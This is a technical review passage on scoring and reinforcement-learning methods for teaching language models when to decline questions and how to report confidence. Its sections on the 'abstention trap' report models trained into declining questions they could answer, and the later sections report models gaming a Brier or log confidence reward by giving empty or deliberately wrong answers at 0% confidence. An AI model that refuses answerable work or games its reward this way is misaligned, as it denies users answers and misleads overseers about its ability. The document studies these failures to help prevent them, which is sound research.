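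Giving accuracy twice the weight removes most of this incentive, but on the version 1.1 figures, Claude Fable 5.1's score would barely fall if it declined a few questions that it could answer correctly. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because a correct answer always raises it by the same amount.

### Can one penalty suit everyone?

No single penalty suits every user, as the example of the lawyer showed, so Kalai and colleagues recommend testing models at several stated penalties. An evaluator who publishes the three counts also lets readers calculate a net score with their own penalty. But that score describes how the model behaved under the instructions it received, and the model might have declined more often if those instructions had stated a high penalty for errors.

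Another objection is that a stated penalty tests two abilities at once. A model may do badly because it can't tell which of its answers are doubtful, or because it can tell but ignores the instruction. Moon's small models barely responded to a stated threshold, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they could judge their own answers. The four large models in the SimpleQA experiment did respond, and with one exception they declined more at each higher threshold.

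A risk-coverage curve helps to separate a model's ability to judge its answers from its ability to follow instructions about when to decline. If a model's most confident answers are nearly always right but it declines equally often at every penalty, it can judge its answers but isn't following the instructions. If it declines more as the penalty rises but its remaining answers are no more accurate, it is following the instructions but failing to pick out the answers most likely to be wrong.

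Stated penalties are also unrealistic, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without stated penalties are closer to normal use. A model that declines sensibly when the instructions set a 75% confidence threshold may still guess freely when a user just asks a question, so it needs to be tested both with and without a stated threshold.

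A net score can also hide low coverage. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, a model that gets 30 questions right and declines 70 scores 30, and so does a model that gets 65 right and 35 wrong. Raising the penalty to 3 leaves the first model at 30 and reduces the second to −40, but the evaluator can show the difference without a second penalty by reporting coverage, which is 30% for the first model and 100% for the second.

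All these measures depend on how the grader treats hedged answers. Jackson and colleagues give their grading model an example in which the question is who first proposed a certain thought experiment. The reply is an admission of not knowing, followed by two possible names, Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet. Jackson and colleagues instruct the grader to count the reply as declined, though a user might well find it useful. Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as deliberately simple, and would like future tests to deal with replies such as "I would guess".

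### What to report

An evaluator should first report the shares of questions that the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines under ordinary instructions, since most people will use the model with such instructions. Readers can calculate every measure in the first table from these three numbers, including a net score with any penalty they choose. Accuracy when answering is also worth reporting because users can judge from it how far to trust an answer, but it should always appear with coverage.

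The evaluator should then run the test again with instructions to guess. Accuracy on this run shows how much the model knows when it isn't being cautious, and comparing the two runs shows whether it declined the questions it was likely to get wrong. GPT-5-mini's second run showed that it knew slightly more than o4-mini and that it had been declining questions it would mostly have got wrong.

Net scores at two or three stated penalties show whether the model becomes more careful when the penalty for errors rises. They belong next to the score for declining everything, which is always zero. Without that comparison, a reader might think −4 is a respectable score because another model got −51.

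If the model gives usable confidence levels, a risk-coverage curve shows how many questions it could answer at any error rate a user is willing to accept. The curve is more useful than the area under it, because a hospital that needs an error rate below 2% can look up the coverage at that rate and ignore the rest of the curve.

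## What happens when a model is trained with a reward for declining?

Rewarding a language model for declining can cut its errors by more than half, but it can also teach the model to decline almost every question, including ones it could answer. A rational forecaster decides about each question separately, but each small training step changes how a model treats many questions at once.

### Learning from sampled answers

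In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely, and how strongly.

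Suppose a group has two right answers with a reward of 1 and six wrong ones with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.5. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, known as the KL penalty.

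### A reward with three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a ternary reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. They compared it with a two-valued reward that gives −1 for anything except a correct answer, so declining scores the same as answering wrongly.

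They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small open models, on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG's test questions when the model also received documents from a search.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

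The model trained with the ternary reward gave about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the model trained with the two-valued reward. On questions that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% of the time, while some other methods got nearly all of them wrong.

Without documents, the models declined much more often after training. On average across four sets of questions, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61% to 13%, but its right answers also fell, from 23% to 19%, and it declined more than two thirds of the questions.

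The ternary version of Llama still attempted nearly all school mathematics problems, declining only 2.7%, and got slightly more right than before. An older method, R-Tuning, fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. After R-Tuning, Llama declined 91% of the mathematics problems, although it had originally got 83% of them right.

### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had less success with the same reward in *KARL*, where they trained Llama on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Early in training, the model declined more and more questions and gave fewer right answers. They report that models often end up declining everything, which they call the "abstention trap". This abstention collapse is hard to reverse because the model learns nothing from a group of responses that are all refusals, since they all get the same reward.

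They traced the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, which were the most common groups from which the model could learn about declining. In these groups, a refusal always gets an above-average reward. With two refusals and six wrong answers, each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as each right answer got in the earlier example. Training therefore pushes the model towards declining as strongly as towards a correct answer.

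A model should learn to decline if it doesn't know the answer. But a model with a 10% chance of being right will get eight attempts in a row wrong 43% of the time, so a group of wrong answers doesn't prove that it couldn't learn to answer. The training can also make the model decline questions that it already answers well.

The collapse isn't always complete. In the final comparison on Natural Questions, the ternary version of Llama still answered 46% of the questions, though Qwen answered only 17%.

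### Why the pull back fades

The KL penalty should prevent a collapse, since a model that used to answer nearly everything has to change a great deal to decline nearly everything. Che and colleagues show why it may not. They treat the model as first choosing whether to answer, with probability a. Training changes the log-odds of answering, v, which were v₀ in the original model. The two forces on v are

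push from the reward = a(1 − a) × (expected score from answering)

pull from the KL penalty = a(1 − a) × β × (v₀ − v)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Both contain a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and only 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. The pull back towards the original model therefore fades along with the learning signal. The two forces do balance eventually, but with a penalty of typical strength this may happen only when the chance of answering is about one in ten trillion.

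The fading alone wouldn't silence a model on questions it can answer. Answering those has a positive expected score, so the reward pushes the model to answer them. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate setting for each question would end up close to the rational choice on every one. In their analysis, a collapse requires three conditions:

- Declining is a separate action that the model can choose during training.
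- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The model's decisions about different questions depend on a shared and limited signal of confidence, so what it learns from hard questions also affects easy ones.

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance that the model answers correctly, and the rest are easy, with a 95% chance. A wrong answer loses 4.5 points. Answering a hard question then loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. Since hard questions are also four times as common, together they push the model towards declining about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it towards answering. If the model can't yet tell the two kinds apart, it learns to decline both.

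Someone watching the average reward would think training was going well even as the model collapsed into declining every question. Answering everything earns −2.36 per question, declining everything earns 0, and the best possible policy, answering only the easy questions, earns 0.145. Declining everything therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement over answering everything.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem once answers become rare. In a group with seven refusals and one answer, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9, so the penalty is effectively 1. In this example, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%, and training encourages some of the guesses that the larger penalty was meant to discourage.

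### Questions the model could still answer

Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of hard and easy trivia questions much like the one in the example. The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "decline", so the researchers could directly read its probability of answering. They didn't divide by the standard deviation, so that step could not have caused a collapse.

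The researchers tracked 500 questions outside the training set that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training.

Each of the three collapsed models had a control run with no rewards on the hard questions and everything else the same, including the KL penalty. The median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the collapse. At the end of training, the learning signal was 0 in the collapsed models, compared with 108 in a control run, and the pull from the KL penalty had almost vanished too.

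A larger model with seven billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps, but later recovered. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The average probability was only 0.65, so the model still often declined questions it could answer. The theory predicts a late recovery because the model slowly gets better at telling easy questions from hard ones. But this was a single run, and a developer who stopped it after 6,000 steps would have missed the recovery.

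Che and colleagues see no contradiction with the success of Wei and colleagues. The ternary reward has a penalty of 1, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't distort the threshold, and the training questions may have been easy enough that a model could answer everything without losing points overall. The published figures partly support this explanation. With documents, Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones before training. Without documents, Qwen got 31% of the CRAG questions right and 48% wrong before training, yet it still answered about a third of them afterward.

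The experiment shows that a collapse can happen in this way, but not how often it does. The researchers chose a mixture of questions that met their conditions, and the model had to decide whether to answer before writing anything else. They didn't test ordinary refusals, which a model can give after thinking about the question. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience show that a large commercial model can decline many questions without collapsing.

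### Is the abstention payoff a useful dial?

Developers would like to control how often a model declines by changing the payoff for declining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a payoff of r sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + r)/2. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, call the payoff a direct "control knob". They trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options and an added "I don't know". Wei and colleagues also tried three payoffs with Llama on CRAG. The table shows how often each model declined.

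| Payoff | Threshold | Granite 2B, medical exam | Qwen 4B, medical exam | Llama 8B, CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% | not tested |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% | not tested |
| 0.5 | 75% | not tested | not tested | 34% |

All three models declined more often as the payoff rose. The rate rose fairly smoothly for Qwen and Llama, but Granite went from declining 7% of questions to 78% with a single increase in the payoff. Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so small differences in their results mean little.

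In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that adjusting the payoff for declining gave much less control over how often the model answered. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of open-ended factual questions, with payoffs for declining from −1 to 0. At −1, the same payoff as for a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, it answered far fewer questions, and raising the payoff further made little difference.

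They also trained each of three models with payoffs for declining of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the payoffs in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 answered 52%, 51% and 47% of questions, although its confidence threshold for answering should have risen from 25% to 75%. With the highest payoff, 62% of its answers were right, so it earned about 0.25 per answer on average and would have earned more by declining every question for 0.5 each.

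The type of question probably explains part of the disagreement. A blind guess among four options earns −0.5 on average, so a model has no reason to decline when declining also earns −0.5, and neither of Jha and colleagues' models did. A blind guess at an open-ended question is almost always wrong. When declining earns −0.9, a model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 5%, so some of the sudden drop would be expected from a rational model.

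GRPO may make the drop larger. In a group of two refusals and six wrong answers, each refusal has an advantage of +1.73 whether the payoff for refusing is 0 or −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The payoff affects the advantage of refusals only in groups that also contain a right answer, and such groups should be more common when there are only four options.

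But the type of question can't be the whole explanation. Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems, after first fine-tuning it to decline ones it had got wrong. Its refusals rose gradually with the payoff for declining, from 5% at −0.95 to 44% at −0.5 and 96% at 0. On the medical questions, the same preparation almost entirely removed the payoff's effect, and the model declined between 4% and 8% at every payoff they tried. Without the preparation, Granite never declined the mathematics problems at a payoff of −0.25. The original model had almost never declined them, so training had almost no refusals to reinforce.

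These studies used different models, questions and training methods, so they don't show which difference matters most. For now, a developer can't choose a payoff from the threshold formula and expect the matching coverage. To find a suitable payoff, the developer has to train a new model for each one and measure how often it declines.

### Payoffs that depend on the question

Gao and colleagues tried to avoid the trap by making the reward for declining depend on whether the model could answer the question. If at least one response in a group of responses to a question is right, declining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, declining earns +1. Training has two stages. In the first, part of the data uses a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups containing only wrong answers and refusals have no effect on training. The second stage uses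 the new reward for all questions.

On Natural Questions, this version of Llama got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the ternary reward. It does better on the net score used earlier only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a right one. The rule also encourages some poor guesses. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt will get at least one of eight attempts right 57% of the time, and training then discourages it from declining.

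Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, vary the payoff more gradually. If p is the share of right answers among the attempts in a group, excluding refusals, the payoff for declining is

1 − 2p

The reward for declining is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. The threshold for answering is still 50%, because answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, where p is the probability of answering correctly. This reward changes only how strongly training favours the better choice.

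Putting this payoff directly into GRPO can reduce the advantage of right answers to hard questions, even though those answers are especially valuable. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two refusals, the new payoff for declining is 0.67. This raises the group's average reward and its standard deviation, so the right answer's advantage falls from 2.12 to 1.54. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate the advantages with the ordinary ternary reward and then add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each refusal.

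The researchers tested the method on a benchmark that includes questions with false premises, missing information, or unknown answers. It did better than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, measured by a score that combines how many unanswerable questions the model declined and how many of its refusals were justified. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the method would win at least 17 comparisons about 36% of the time if the two were equally good, and the researchers trained each model only once. The method also gives refusals an even larger advantage when every attempt fails, so it doesn't remove the push toward refusing that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap.

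### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A single model could serve different users if it learned to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). For a threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer −t, and declining 0. They trained the model with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%.

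For comparison, other copies of the model received the same prompts in training, but their reward was always calculated as if the threshold were 75%. Matching the reward to the threshold in the prompt improved the average score by 0.036 per question on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. But the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and in one of the three pairs of runs, matching lowered the score.

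The threshold in the prompt had little effect on either version. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points with the matching reward and by 2.2 points with the fixed one. Training did reduce coverage overall, from 79% of the questions for the original model to 28% for the version with the matching reward. The average score rose from −0.141 to +0.009, barely above the zero a model would get for declining everything.

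One difficulty is that the threshold has no effect on training when every sampled response is an answer. Suppose a group has eight answers, two of them right. At a threshold of 65%, right answers earn 0.35 and wrong ones −0.65. At 85%, they earn 0.15 and −0.85. In both cases, right answers are 0.75 above the group's average and wrong ones 0.25 below it, so training has the same effect. The model can learn what the threshold means only from groups that include both answers and refusals. Each run also used only 504 questions, so longer training might work better.

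### Answering in training, declining in use

Developers can avoid these problems by making the model answer every question during training and deciding later which answers to show. Che and colleagues tested this as an alternative to rewarding refusals. Their model reported its confidence in every answer, and they scored these reports with the Brier score. They also rewarded right answers, since otherwise a model can improve its confidence score by giving worse answers to hard questions. In use, the system hides any answer whose reported confidence is below the threshold.

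The learning signal doesn't fade here as it did before. If the model has a chance u of being right and reports c, the Brier score pushes the report towards u with a strength of 2(u − c). A model that reports 5% when it is right 95% of the time therefore gets a strong push to raise its report. The model also answers every question, so the grader can always check whether it was right.

The smaller Qwen model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% during training, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. The confidence reports came from a small added component that read the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

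Zhang and colleagues trained models only to give right answers, then used a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to show. Their best estimator was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. They compared this system with the ternary reward at the same coverage.

On average, the probe system's error rate among answered questions was 1.5 percentage points lower than the ternary reward's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. This lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, where the difference was 5 points. On the other two models, the ternary reward was ahead by an average of 0.3 points, so the two methods were about equally accurate there. But the probe system's threshold for answering can be changed without retraining, so a hospital and a trivia app could use the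 same model with different thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained with the ternary reward weren't especially good at choosing which questions to decline. The original model would have got 84.3% of the declined questions wrong. The figure was about the same, 84.6%, when the researchers took an untrained model, sampled ten extra answers to each question, and withheld the model's answer where the extra ones disagreed most in meaning. The trained models made fewer errors mainly because training had improved their answers.

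A system can also stop before it finishes an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate a model's chance of reaching the right answer as it works through a problem. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the system stops when this chance falls below the abstention payoff. On difficult mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it always answered. When the system stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods they tested. Stopping early also saves the computation needed to finish answers that are likely to be wrong.

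All these systems depend on the quality of their confidence estimates. Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model to judge whether the original model's answers were right. On TriviaQA, the system using this copy showed 31% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the original model's own confidence, showed 20% of the answers, and 23% of those were wrong. But they had adjusted the confidence estimates using only TriviaQA questions, and when they applied the same system to Natural Questions, 43% of the answers it showed were wrong. It scored slightly worse there than it would have by declining every question.

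## Can a model game a confidence score by choosing its answer?

A model can get a perfect confidence score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it. Developers can remove the incentive to do this by adding a large enough reward for correct answers.

The loophole exists because the model chooses the answer that its confidence refers to. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model to forecast news events, the model's output couldn't affect whether the events happened. But a model that answers a question and reports its confidence is forecasting whether its own answer is right. If it is asked which city hosted a certain conference in 1987, it might think Vienna has a 30% chance of being right. It could also answer "banana" and be sure that this answer is wrong.

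### Why a wrong answer scores best

Suppose the reward is the Brier score with its sign flipped, and the model's answer has a chance q of being right. The model does best to report q, and it then earns on average

−q(1 − q)

For Vienna, this is −0.21. Answering "banana" with 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible reward, and requires no knowledge. A model that knows the right city and reports 100% confidence also earns 0.

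The scoring rule is still strictly proper, since the model believes "banana" has a 0% chance of being correct. The model has in effect swapped a hard question for an easy one. Karl did something similar when he skipped the coin flips, but he could choose only from the questions on the organiser's list, whereas a model can make any question easy by giving an answer it knows is wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, showed that this happens in practice. They further trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B that got 63% of its test questions right, using the Brier reward alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. This gave it a perfect Brier score of 0, which would rank it first in the study if that score were the only measure.

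### How large must the reward for a right answer be?

Suppose the model also earns a points for a right answer, whatever confidence it reports. Honest confidence is still the best report, and the average reward for it becomes

aq − q(1 − q) = q² + (a − 1)q

The slope of this curve is 2q + a − 1, which is lowest at q = 0, where it equals a − 1. If a is at least 1, the reward never falls as q rises, so the model can't gain by giving a worse answer. If a is less than 1, an answer beats "banana" only if its chance of being correct is above 1 − a.

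| Points for a right answer (a) | Average reward for Vienna (q = 0.3) | Reward for "banana" at 0% | When a real answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.21 | 0 | Never |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | 0 | Above a 50% chance |
| 1 | +0.09 | 0 | Above a 0% chance |

A correctness term that is too small therefore creates an unintended answer threshold. With a = 0.5, the model maximizes its expected score by trying on easy questions and deliberately answering hard ones wrong. A developer could easily miss this, because overall accuracy may still rise during training.

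Values of a above 1 are also safe, but they make honesty a smaller part of the reward. But a = 1 gives little reward for improving on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With a = 2, these gains are 0.11 and 0.27.

The log score is harder to repair. Its slope is a + ln(q/(1 − q)), which goes to minus infinity as q approaches 0, so no finite value of a is large enough for every question. With a = 1, "banana" is the better choice unless the model has at least about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the log score gave the invalid answer on nearly every question and got none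 right, while the one trained with correctness plus the Brier reward got 34% right.

A developer who prefers the log score can stop the model from reporting extremely low confidence. If the lowest confidence it can report is about 0.5%, a correctness term of 5.3 is enough.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple test for any proper rule. At a confidence close to 0, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. With the Brier reward and a = 0.5, a right answer at 0% confidence earns −0.5 and a wrong one earns 0, so the scheme fails. With a = 1, both earn 0 and the scheme passes. Checking near 0 is enough because, at any confidence q, the slope of the honest reward equals the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, and convexity makes this difference smallest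 at 0.

### Training with correctness and confidence together

Damani and colleagues used a = 1. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they left out one paragraph for a third of the questions and both for another third. The test questions came with both paragraphs.

The table shows accuracy and calibration error. To calculate calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions, on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science.

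| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Brier only, applied to the confidence report | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |

Adding the Brier reward barely reduced accuracy and made the confidence reports much better calibrated. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, accuracy was 72.7% with the Brier reward and 72.9% without it, and the reward lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

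The last row shows another way to close the loophole. The researchers took the model they had trained for correctness and used the Brier reward to train only its confidence report and the reasoning behind it. Since this training didn't act on the answers, the model couldn't learn to spoil them. But its confidence reports were somewhat worse than those of the model that learned both skills together.

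### When does a model exploit the loophole?

Tan and colleagues compared 13 reward schemes on Qwen2.5 3B, using two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath), the original HotpotQA questions, and a modified version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. They also trained Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B on some of these sets, with largely similar results. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B. In the modified HotpotQA, easy questions include both paragraphs needed to answer them, and hard questions include neither.

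| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard | Original HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% | 65.7% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Brier, a = 0.5 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0% | 31.9% | 65.1% |
| Log score, a = 1 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 27.5% | 64.7% |
| Brier, a = 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% | 65.0% |

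The log score alone also brought accuracy close to zero. With the half-strength correctness term, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy modified questions and more than half on the hard ones, much as the theory predicts. At the end of training, some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, it almost completely stopped giving right answers.

But the same half-strength term did no visible harm on BigMath or the original HotpotQA. Question difficulty may explain part of this. When rewarded only for correctness, the model got about two thirds of the questions right on those two sets, but fewer than half on the other two. A model that can't yet tell hard questions from easy ones gains from giving up only if its average chance of being right is below 50%.

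This can't be the whole explanation, because the model learned to tell easy BigMath questions from hard ones. Under the half-strength reward, its average confidence was about 88% on the easy ones and 46% on the hard ones, and it kept trying to answer both. A model learns only from the responses it produces in training, and perhaps this one rarely produced a wrong answer with very low confidence. Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

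Damani and colleagues also found a case where a model didn't exploit the loophole. They trained it on their version of HotpotQA with the log score and a = 1, and it still got 59.5% of the test questions right, while Tan and colleagues' smaller model got only 20% right on similar questions under the same reward. The 59.5% covers only questions with both paragraphs present, so we can't tell from it whether the larger model had given up on questions where they were missing. Either way, a developer who sees no gaming on one set of questions has little reason to expect the same on another.

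The schemes that passed Tan and colleagues' test mostly kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. The main exception was a scheme that punishes confident mistakes very heavily. Training with it gave 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath questions, compared with 53% for correctness-only training. Passing the test means the model gains nothing from deliberate errors, but training can still go badly.

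Wrong answers can have other causes too. Damani and colleagues trained one model on mathematics after first showing it examples of how to analyse uncertainty. On other subjects, it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. The reward had a = 1, so it gave the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, even though this looks like sabotage. Adding a warning against arbitrary numbers to the prompt raised accuracy on those subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%, so most of the problem was probably a habit from the mathematics training.

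### The same reward comes from averaging over thresholds

A developer also gets correctness plus the Brier reward by averaging penalty rules over every possible answer threshold. Under the penalty rule for a threshold t, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −t/(1 − t), and declining scores 0. The model always answers and reports a confidence c, and the system shows the answer only if c is above t. The developer doesn't know which threshold users will want, so she averages the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weight 2(1 − t) on each. The weights add up to 1, with three quarters of the total on thresholds below 50%.

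The system shows the answer only at thresholds below c, so a right answer earns

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

and a wrong answer earns

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

This equals 1 point for a right answer, or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. At 80% confidence, for example, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64 by either calculation.

Because the score is an average of penalty rules, a model also can't gain by making deliberate errors. Under each rule, the best expected score is 0 until the chance of being right reaches the threshold and rises after that, so lowering that chance never helps. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every scheme meeting their conditions is a weighted combination of penalty rules, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. The scheme that did badly on DeepMath, for instance, gives all thresholds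 equal weight. A right answer then earns c and a wrong one c + ln(1 − c), so a mistake made with 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived correctness plus Brier from the version of the penalty rule that scores a right answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and declining 2t − 1. With those scores, weighting all thresholds equally gives the same result.

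They had first tried putting a random threshold in each prompt and rewarding the model accordingly. Qwen3 4B declined about equally often whatever the threshold, and declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. Terven and colleagues got similarly disappointing results. With the averaged reward, the model doesn't have to learn how to respond to each threshold, because a single answer and its confidence report determine the score at all of them.

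Wu and colleagues then measured how much hiding doubtful answers improved the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the improvement on a logarithmic scale was 0.806 for the small model using their method and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose by factors of 2.2 and 1.2, respectively.

Rewarding a model for declining below a single confidence threshold teaches it much less about its confidence than correctness plus Brier does. Damani and colleagues also trained a model that earned 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they told it to answer everything and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31, ten times that of the model trained with correctness plus Brier. The model rewarded for declining had only needed to learn whether its chance of being right was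 above 50%. Che and colleagues avoided this problem by using correctness plus Brier in the experiment where their model answered every question during training.

### Can users rely on the stated confidence?

A small calibration error doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets 62% of questions right and reports 62% confidence every time has a calibration error of 0, but its reports don't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Its Brier score would be 0.24. Damani and colleagues' model scored 0.21 on HotpotQA, so its reports were only a little more informative than a constant 62%. If we pick one of its right answers and one of its wrong ones at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 69% of the time.

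The confidence reports were more useful on BigMath, where Tan and colleagues' model had a Brier score of 0.15. It would have scored 0.22 if it had reported its average accuracy every time.

Confidence is less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. The calibration error on other sets of questions is 0.21, much better than 0.46 but still large. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one could be right, the total should have been at most 100%, but on unfamiliar questions it was often higher. A user who asked twice could get two contradictory answers, both with high confidence.

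All these experiments used small models, with at most eight billion parameters, and the benefit varied by model. For Qwen3 8B, the same reward reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. Larger models might report their confidence more accurately, but they might also learn more readily to give wrong answers on purpose.

The questions also had short answers that a program could mark right or wrong. A long reply may be only partly right, and then "the chance that the answer is right" has no clear meaning. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having the model state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution, but they still trained it on whether the final answer was right. If the grader sometimes rejects the right answer, even a model that knows that answer should report less than 100% confidence.

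Questions that can't be answered from the information given are especially awkward to grade. In the modified HotpotQA, "Unknown" counts as wrong even when both necessary paragraphs are missing, so a model trained with correctness plus Brier does best by guessing and reporting low confidence. Many users would rather be told that the information is missing. To train a model to say so, the developer would have to mark that reply as correct on those questions. The model could then give it with 100% confidence.
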